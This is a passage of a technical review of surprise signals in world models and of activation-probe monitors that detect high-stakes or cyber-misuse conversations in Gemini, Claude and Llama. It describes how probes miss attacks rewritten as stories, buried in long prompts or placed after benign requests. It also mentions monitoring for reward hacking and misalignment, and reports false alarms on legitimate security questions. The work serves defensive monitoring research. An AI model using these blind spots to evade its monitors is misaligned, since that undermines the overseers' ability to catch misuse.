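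Their main experiment controls for the kind of movement. A computer-generated ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Stopping at the platform and falling through the gap are normal, and the other two combinations are impossible. Each movement is identical in both settings, so a detector that responds only to the kind of movement will get one setting right and the other wrong.

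V-JEPA2 took the first 12 frames of each clip as input and predicted the hidden states for the remaining 36. The researchers fitted one threshold on 24 random set-ups and tested it on 256 new ones.

| Measure | Solid platform | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible event | ball stops | ball falls |
| Impossible event | ball passes through | ball stops in mid-air |
| AUROC | 0.083 | 0.882 |
| Possible clips flagged | 100% | 37.9% |
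| Impossible clips missed | 45.7% | 0.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 27.1% | 80.7% |

Across both settings, balanced accuracy was 53.9%, and the detector flagged about 69% of possible clips. Stopping caused a higher average error than falling in both settings. Impossible events therefore scored higher than possible ones over the gap, where stopping is impossible, but lower on the platform, where falling is impossible. Flagging low errors instead of high ones would fix the platform results but ruin the gap results.

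The stopping and falling clips share their first 12 frames, so the model made one prediction for both. On average, that prediction was closer to the falling clip, even when a platform was in the ball's way. The model may tend to predict that falling objects keep falling, although differences in what is visible after the fall could also contribute.

The detector flagged all 256 examples of an object landing on a solid surface and staying there, which is one of the most common events a household robot would see. The test covers only one kind of event in simple synthetic scenes, but it shows that a result from one setting can reverse in another, since the detector would have looked good on a benchmark that contained only gaps.

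V-JEPA2's hidden states contain weak information about whether an event is physically possible, even though its prediction error did not reliably reflect that information in the falling-ball test. Hristov and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states using IntPhys2, a separate benchmark of possible and impossible events. The classifiers identified impossible events with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

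### Still frames and changed colours

A clip that repeats one frame never changes, so it should be easy to predict. Hristov and colleagues tested this on 192 videos from the Physion++ dataset that show objects colliding, toppling or being pushed. They split each video into 16-frame windows and compared each window with three still versions, which repeated its first, middle or last frame. On average, about 84% of a video's windows scored no higher than the average of their three still versions.

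The videos contain no impossible events and the researchers set no threshold, so this isn't a false-positive rate. The software also encodes the whole window before making its prediction, so the frames to be predicted can influence the result. Still, low movement does not guarantee a low error. The higher errors on perfectly still clips may occur because such clips are rare in the training videos.

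Movement still affects the score in ordinary footage. In an exploratory analysis of 273 windows from ten other videos, prediction error correlated at 0.60 with the average change in the pixels. Shifting every hue throughout a window lowered the average error by only 0.003, whereas the still versions had an average error 0.028 higher than the originals. A tinted camera lens might therefore make a scene look slightly more predictable.

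Comparing hidden states directly would have the same problem with colour. Hristov and colleagues altered videos and measured how far V-JEPA2's final state moved, as a percentage of the typical cosine distance between unrelated videos. A hue shift of 90 degrees moved it by 8.0%, while replacing a possible event with an impossible one moved it by 2.1%. A threshold on the size of the change would therefore flag the harmless colour shift before the impossible event.

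### Corruptions that multiply the error

Prediction error is a much better sign of surprise when the violation is severe. In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) tested small world models on two simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). They recorded the error for a normal step, corrupted the same step in one of two ways, and divided the corrupted step's error by the normal step's error.

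The first corruption gives the predictor an action from another clip, so its prediction no longer matches what happened. The second keeps the prediction but replaces the hidden states of the observed future with those from another clip, as if the scene had suddenly changed. The researchers ran both tests on two versions of the model. The SIGReg version learns hidden states that follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the AC-MTM version learns hidden states from which another network can identify the action.

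| Task and model | Error after wrong action | Error after replaced future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PushT, SIGReg | 152 times normal | 1,246 times normal |
| PushT, AC-MTM | 9.6 times normal | 40 times normal |
| Cube, SIGReg | 274 times normal | 835 times normal |
| Cube, AC-MTM | 82 times normal | 434 times normal |

The corrupted step had the higher error in at least 99.95% of clips in every case. In the falling-ball experiment, the average difference between impossible and possible events was about 0.007, or 1.4% of the alarm threshold. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and scores differ. The studies may reach such different results because replacing the future changes the whole scene, while an impossible bounce affects a small part of it.

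The wrong-action test also isolates what prediction error adds to hidden-state change. Corrupting the action does not alter the observed states, so the size of the change between them stays the same and only the prediction error can reveal the problem. In the replaced-future test, the observed state jumps to that of another clip, so a simple measure of change would probably rise too.

Boylan and Hokamp did not set an alarm threshold or measure false positives. They compared each corrupted step with its own normal version, which a monitor wouldn't have. If one scene normally has an error of 1 and another has an error of 20, a tenfold rise in the first scene's error brings it only to 10, so any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the second scene all the time. Ratios in the hundreds leave more room for a fixed threshold, but the amount of room depends on the spread of normal errors.

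A higher ratio doesn't mean a model is better, either. On the cube task, AC-MTM had the lower ratios, but a planner using it to choose actions succeeded more often (78.8% compared with 66.2%). A ratio can be very large simply because the normal error is close to zero.

Hristov and colleagues found that both wrong actions and harmless colour changes raised prediction error in three other world models. In one of them, DINO-WM, a hue shift on PushT raised the average error by 0.050, while reversing the action raised it by only 0.003, even though they had matched the two changes for their effect on the pixels. A detector would therefore need to tolerate new colours before it could rely on errors as small as those from a wrong action.

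### Measuring error where the violation happens

Averaging the error over a whole video can hide a small violation, just as averaging surprisal can hide a few odd tokens. The average can even fall when a violation occurs. Suppose a violation raises the error by 0.07 in each of 20 patches out of 1,000, while unrelated differences lower it by 0.002 in each of the other 980. The total error changes by 1.40 − 1.96 = −0.56, even though it rose as it should in the 20 patches the violation affected.

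Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested whether measuring prediction error locally helps detect impossible events. They used pairs of videos that match except that one contains an impossible event. For each pair, they subtracted the possible video's error from the impossible video's error and counted a positive difference as correct. They did this once over the whole predicted part of the video and once over only the patches and frames where the two videos' objects differed.

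On 150 pairs from a benchmark called Physical Concepts, a small V-JEPA model early in its training gave these results:

| Result | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both measurements correct | 47 |
| Only the local measurement correct | 24 |
| Only the global measurement correct | 19 |
| Neither correct | 60 |

The local and global measurements disagreed on 28.7% of pairs, but localising the error barely improved accuracy. The local measurement was correct on 71 pairs (47%) and the global one on 66 (44%), while guessing would get about half right. Only the global measurement was correct on 19 pairs, and in some of these the useful difference must have come from parts of the scene where no violation occurred. These successes are unlikely to carry over to new scenes.

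Results for other models were mixed. On tests of whether objects move along continuous paths, local measurement raised a large V-JEPA model's accuracy from about 68% to 73%. But it lowered the accuracy of a model trained on children's head-camera videos from about 80% to 54%. All four models scored below 50% on tests of whether moving objects keep their direction, whichever measurement the researchers used.

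As the small model trained, its local error differences grew on the pairs that both measurements got right, but the local signal's overall accuracy on Physical Concepts remained close to 50%. A large error difference is therefore weak evidence that the model's judgement is right.

Xu and Cai present local measurement as a way to diagnose models. A live monitor couldn't use this method, because finding the relevant patches requires the matching possible video. The monitor could instead use the largest error in any patch, but that might often flag ordinary movement. In one pair of videos, three models had higher errors around the object in the possible video. The researchers suspect this happened because the object moved in that video but not in the impossible one.

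### A novelty test without a tuned threshold

An earlier use of a world model as an alarm comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) presents a 2023 method that detects lasting changes in an agent's environment, such as cars in a video game becoming invisible, so that the agent can stop before it acts on outdated experience.

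Their main agent uses DreamerV2, a world model that represents its hidden state as a probability distribution. The method computes four versions of this distribution: B(h, x) from the history h and the current image x, B(h) from the history alone, B(x) from the image alone, and B(0) from neither. With D as the KL divergence, it raises an alarm if

D(B(h, x) ‖ B(h)) > D(B(h, x) ‖ B(0)) − D(B(h, x) ‖ B(x))

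The left side is the Bayesian surprise of the image. The right side measures how much closer a belief based on the image alone is to the full belief than a belief based on no information. In an ordinary scene, the left side might be 1 and the right side 12 − 4 = 8, so there is no alarm. If an unfamiliar image raises the left side to 15 and lowers the right side to 12 − 9 = 3, the left side is now larger and the alarm goes off.

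This is a form of before-and-after change. Because DreamerV2 outputs probabilities, the method can measure the change in belief directly, without assuming that distance between hidden states reflects it. The threshold comes from the model's own distributions, so nobody has to tune it on examples of novelty.

The false-positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment tested. RIQN, an earlier detector based on several prediction models, averaged 31% on Atari games and 28% on simulated robots. Even 1% may be too high for continuous use, because if that rate applies to each step, a robot that acts ten times a second could stop six times a minute.

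Sensitivity varied much more. The method detected invisible cars in the game Freeway almost immediately, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. When the experimenters changed the damping of a simulated four-legged robot, the AUROC was about 0.51 and detection came 90 to 113 steps late on average. Changes in how a body moves can be harder to detect than visual changes.

The method also flagged views that were new to the agent but had always been part of its environment. In one maze, the agent had learned to walk from left to right through a door and had rarely seen the door from the other side. The method was meant to detect a goal that no longer worked, but it often flagged the back of the door, and its accuracy was only 0.49. Training the agent from both sides raised accuracy to 0.91. A robot that has practised one efficient route could raise many false alarms of this kind on its first detour.

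### Why one study divides by the change in state

The methods so far can raise an alarm only after the next observation arrives. A robot that plans by predicting several steps ahead could benefit from an earlier warning. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for signs that a predicted future is about to go wrong. They use "hallucination" to mean a predicted video that looks realistic but differs from what would really happen.

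They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, including robot control, navigation and arcade games. It generates each new hidden state by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. They tested three warning signals:

- Tokenizer residual: the model turns its predicted state into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. A large distance suggests that the imagined scene is unlike the images on which the encoder trained.
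- Flow instability: this measures how far the model's guess at the final state moves between successive refinement steps.
- Inter-seed variance: the model repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures how much the results disagree.

Flow instability measures how much a prediction changes while the model computes it. The compute required varies, because comparing several predictions means running the model several times.

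All three signals rose when a lot was moving in the scene, even if the model was predicting well. Hansen and Wang therefore treated the size of hidden-state change as a nuisance and divided each signal by m, the typical size of that change from one step to the next. For example, a signal of 6 in a busy game with m = 6 becomes 1, while a signal of 2 in a slow task with m = 0.5 becomes 4, so the slow task now looks riskier.

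The table gives AUROCs for two kinds of failure over the 200 tasks. "Action ignored" means giving the model shuffled actions raises its error by no more than 10%. "Scene diverges" means the imagined video is no closer to the real one than a video that repeats the last frame.

| Signal | Action ignored | Scene diverges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenizer residual / m | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability / m | 0.868 | 0.939 |
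| Inter-seed variance / m | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, undivided | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Hidden-state change m alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |

Dividing by m made flow instability a clearly better signal. But m alone did better than undivided flow instability on both failures, and slightly better than the divided tokenizer residual at identifying scenes that diverge. Therefore m, the size of the change, carries information about failure as well as interfering with the other signals.

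Hansen and Wang don't report whether a high or a low m signals failure, but the definitions suggest that a low one does. When almost nothing moves, repeating the last frame is a nearly perfect prediction, so even a good imagined video can fail to beat it. Shuffling the actions also matters less when the actions move little. If this is right, dividing by m may help partly because it raises the scores of tasks with little motion, which are already more likely to count as failures under the definitions. The same bias would also affect their correlation of about −0.80 between each divided signal and the quality of the imagined video, since they measured quality against the same repeated frame.

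For the main analysis, m was an average for each task. Dividing every score in a task by the same number can't change their order, so all the improvement comes from comparisons between tasks. Dividing by m would therefore help an operator who uses one threshold for many tasks, but not a robot with a single job that needs to pick out its riskiest moments. For live data collection, Hansen and Wang used a running estimate of m, which can change the order of scores within a task.

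The tokenizer residual, divided by m, was also higher on unfamiliar tasks. It averaged 1.3 on ten training tasks and 3.9 on ten new ones. After further training on 50 recordings of people playing each task, the average on the new tasks fell to 1.0. This is good evidence that the residual tracks familiarity, but averages over ten tasks don't give a false-positive rate.

The m baseline also directly tests hidden-state change on simulated robot tasks, whereas VLA-FAIL, the robot monitor from the previous section, measures density. If low m does signal failure, an alarm for unusually large changes would flag Hansen and Wang's high-m tasks and miss the low-m ones, where the model failed their tests more often.

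## High-stakes conversations: trained probes and what novelty cannot show

A conversation with a language model is high-stakes if the model's output could cause serious harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used labelled examples to train small classifiers, called activation probes, to recognize such conversations from hidden states. Their results show that hidden states contain a lot of information about stakes. It is much less clear that measuring how unusual a state is, or how far it has moved, could extract this information.

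### Novelty and stakes are separate properties

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | A request for cat names | A routine question about a drug dose |
| Novel | A nonsense poem in an invented language | An unfamiliar alarm code from a chemical plant |

A perfect novelty detector would flag the bottom row, while a stakes detector should flag the right-hand column. The novelty detector's recall on high-stakes conversations would equal the share of them that are novel. If 4% of high-stakes conversations and 2% of the others were novel, it would have 4% recall at a 2% false-positive rate, and measuring novelty better would not help it find the other 96%.

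The same distinction applies to robots. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, note that an unusual camera view may be harmless, while a familiar one may precede a failure. In their simulations, a robot model failed in 43 of 100 episodes with normal images, in 83 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view, and in none of 100 with shifted colours. The colour shift is unlikely to have improved the model's performance, so the runs may have differed in some other way, but altering every image still did not cause a failure.

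### Training examples in matched pairs

To train their probes, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, produce examples in three steps:

1. GPT-4o described pairs of situations on the same subject, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another class loses interest in its composting project.
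2. It wrote a message that someone might send in each situation, keeping the two as similar as possible in tone, language and length.
3. It rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. The researchers discarded messages with ratings from 4 to 7 or confidence below 8.

This produced about 8,000 messages in English, French, German and Hindi.

GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on giveaway words, such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "delightful" for low stakes. The researchers trained a simple classifier on word counts, checked which words it relied on most, and removed the messages that contained the worst of them. Word counts alone classified 88.9% of the training data correctly, so a probe could have done well there by learning little more than vocabulary. But on text from other sources, a classifier based on word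 statistics did much worse than the probe.

### From hidden states to a score

The probes read the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80, where each state has 8,192 entries. Let a(s) be the state at token s of a conversation with S tokens. The main designs compute these scores:

- Last token: θ·a(S)
- Mean: (1/S) × Σ θ·a(s)
- Max of rolling means: the highest average of θ·a(s) over any 40 consecutive tokens
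- Attention: Σ w(s) × v·a(s), with weights w(s) that are proportional to exp(q·a(s)) and add up to 1

Training on the labelled messages sets the vectors θ, v and q. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a score x into a probability that the conversation is high-stakes. A fifth design, the softmax probe, is like the attention probe but uses one vector for both the scores and the weights.

Suppose a message has three tokens, and v·a(s) is 4 for the first and −1 for each of the others. The plain average is 0.67, which gives a probability of 0.66. If q·a(s) is 2 for the first token and 0 for the others, the attention probe gives the first token a weight of 0.79, which raises the probability to 0.95. If q·a(s) is 0 for the first token and 2 for the others, the first token's weight is 0.06 and the probability falls to 0.34.

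The attention probe made a mistake of the second kind on a request that mentioned a jammer. The word "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes.

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, and the last-token probe was consistently poor. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the evidence about stakes is often spread over the whole conversation. This is a reason to be cautious about detectors that read only the last token's state, such as Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF).

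### Results on six other datasets

The test data came from six existing collections: conversations involving harmful requests, AI models using tools, doctors' notes, doctor–patient conversations, social-media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful replies. Only the tool-use collection was synthetic. All six differed markedly from the probe's training data, and half the examples in each were high-stakes. A detector that only recognized unfamiliar data would therefore have flagged the examples that weren't high-stakes too.

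The attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 over the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic messages. Probes on two smaller models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.913 and 0.887.

The researchers compared the probes with monitors, which were separate language models that read each conversation. Some monitors followed a prompt asking about the stakes, and others had been fine-tuned on the same synthetic messages. The probe did better than monitors with one billion parameters and about as well as those with 8 to 12 billion. The best monitor was a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, for which the paper gives an average AUROC of 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

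The probe's main advantage is that it needs little compute. It takes about 16,000 operations per token, while a monitor with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many.

At a 1% false-positive rate, though, the probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Neither would be reliable enough to act alone. Mahato and Ren's robot probe had a similar gap between AUROC and practical use. Its AUROC for identifying the moments before a failure was 0.972 on the tasks and starting positions used in training, yet it raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode with normal images.

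GPT-4o labelled the test data too, and the researchers again discarded the ambiguous cases. The AUROCs therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o on fairly clear examples, while a deployed monitor would also have to handle ambiguous ones. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of it and with each other on 78%.

Labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run can improve it quickly. Adding 32 examples helped noticeably, and with more the probe outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

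### Misleading words and missing context

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote difficult prompts by hand. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Humour and ethical-sounding language, such as a call for "responsible money laundering", sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request. Putting a harmful request after an ordinary one, such as planning a trip to Barcelona, could also lower the score.

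On the mental-health posts, the probe did worse than nearly all the language-model monitors. It wrongly flagged many very short remarks with almost no context, such as "What's the schedule?"

A more basic problem is that the stakes may not be clear from the text. Looking up a share price is usually routine, but it can be high-stakes if a financial company relies on the answer to trade in real time. The probe missed many such cases in the tool-use data. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the potential harm from an AI agent grows with its access and the stakes of its setting. The operator often knows both and could set a lower alarm threshold for an agent that can move money than for one that only answers questions.

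### A cheap filter and a costly reviewer

A probe that is too weak to use alone can still select conversations for a more capable monitor to check. In this two-stage design, the probe's false alarms use extra computing time but don't interrupt users, so more of them are acceptable.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the recall of the two stages, and f₁ and f₂ their false-positive rates. If the stages make independent errors and both must flag a conversation, then, as *Agentic Security* (2026) sets out,

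combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 10,000 are high-stakes. In the table, the best language-model monitor has 55% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The strict probe has a measured recall of 43% at the same false-positive rate. The loose probe flags 30% of ordinary conversations, within the 20–40% range that McKenzie and colleagues consider reasonable for a filter. Its 95% recall is assumed for illustration.

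| Set-up | Conversations the monitor reads | High-stakes ones caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor alone | 1,000,000 | 5,500 | 9,900 |
| Strict probe, then monitor | 14,200 | 2,365 | 99 |
| Loose probe, then monitor | 306,500 | 5,225 | 2,970 |

The strict probe cuts the monitor's work by more than 98%, but it discards 5,700 high-stakes conversations, so even a perfect monitor could catch no more than 4,300. The loose probe discards only 500, but the monitor has to read 31% of all conversations. The probe itself uses negligible compute in both cases.

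The reduction in false alarms depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the monitor repeated all of the strict probe's mistakes, all 9,900 of the probe's false alarms would remain. According to *Agentic Security*, two stages tend to make the same mistakes when they use the same family of models with different prompts.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried sending the second stage the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, where they expected the probe to be least certain, and averaging the two stages' scores. With this rule, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well reading 40% of the conversations as reading all of them. They don't recommend the rule for deployment, where the aim would be to send likely high-stakes conversations for further processing. The rule also leaves a high-stakes conversation unreviewed if its probe score is far below the median.

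### Probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind now uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This target is narrower than high-stakes conversations in general, which include honest questions about drug doses as well as misuse.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the deployment. The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly with short prompts, then tested them on prompts that differed from the training data, including long prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The table gives error rates in per cent for a standard attention probe, the same design trained with long prompts, the probe selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate monitor.

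| Prompts | Attention probe | With long training prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Short attacks missed | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
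| Multi-turn attacks missed | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The standard probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks inside long prompts. It computes a weighted average over all tokens, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a short harmful request. Training with long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe needed only short training prompts, because it averages over windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result.

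Taking a maximum instead risks false alarms on long prompts. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of at least one. A probe variant that used the highest-scoring individual tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. A threshold chosen on short conversations may therefore fail on long ones, and the same could happen with a monitor that uses the largest hidden-state change in a conversation.

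The false alarm rate also depends on what harmless prompts are about. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security, so people who work in security would trigger far more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues accepted this when they set the thresholds, weighting a false alarm on an unrelated prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a security question.

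They also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe clears prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high scores, and Flash classifies the rest. With 8% of prompts sent to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either model alone, though the error bars were wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The cost depends on both the number and length of the prompts sent to Flash.

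The researchers report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### Probes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from live traffic and describes a system for detecting jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

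In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or about one refusal for every 110 escalations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% if the system runs on Claude Opus 4.0.

The 0.05% refusal rate includes both correct refusals and mistakes. Nobody labelled the traffic, so the false-positive rate wasn't measured, but it can't have been much higher than 0.05% if nearly all the traffic was harmless. Recall can't be estimated from unlabelled traffic. The evidence on recall comes from people paid to attack the system, who found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give the share of real attacks that the probe fails to escalate.

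Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports pairing a probe with a different kind of second stage. But on its own, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the external classifiers did. Anthropic expected a similar problem when it introduced probes for cyber misuse. According to Fortune (2026), it acknowledged that they would create friction for legitimate security researchers.

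Other groups use probes to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring, which uses activation probes as its first layer. Later layers include a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a human response. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task.

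### What labels provide that size cannot

None of the studies by McKenzie and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues, or Cunningham and colleagues tested whether hidden-state change can detect high stakes without labelled examples. The closest evidence is the test on undisguised harmful requests to Llama-3-8B, where LCF did far worse than a detector trained on labelled examples. Harmful requests are only one kind of high-stakes input, and the routine drug question is probably harder to detect by how unusual it is.

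Labels mainly provide a direction, as they did for TaskTracker. If reading a high-stakes message changes a two-entry hidden state by (3, 10) and reading a low-stakes one changes it by (−3, 10), the changes are the same size, so no threshold on size can separate them. A trained probe can, by using the sign of the first entry.

Training on labels also teaches the probe which differences don't matter. In the synthetic training data, both classes include angry and polite messages of varying length, so tone and length don't predict the label well. Measuring only the size of the hidden-state change provides no such correction for the ordinary causes of large changes.

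The disadvantage of trained probes is that someone has to decide in advance what the labels should cover. McKenzie and colleagues warn that overlooking a relevant kind of risk would leave a blind spot. A measure that doesn't use labels might detect some of the missed cases, but only where the overlooked risk also produces an unusual hidden state or change.

Researchers could use the matched pairs for a fair test by measuring the before-and-after change for both messages in each pair and counting how often the high-stakes message causes the larger change. A result near 50% would mean that the size of the change carries little information about stakes when subject, tone and length are similar. If the result were well above 50%, researchers could then add the size of the change to a trained probe and check whether recall improves at a 1% false-positive rate.
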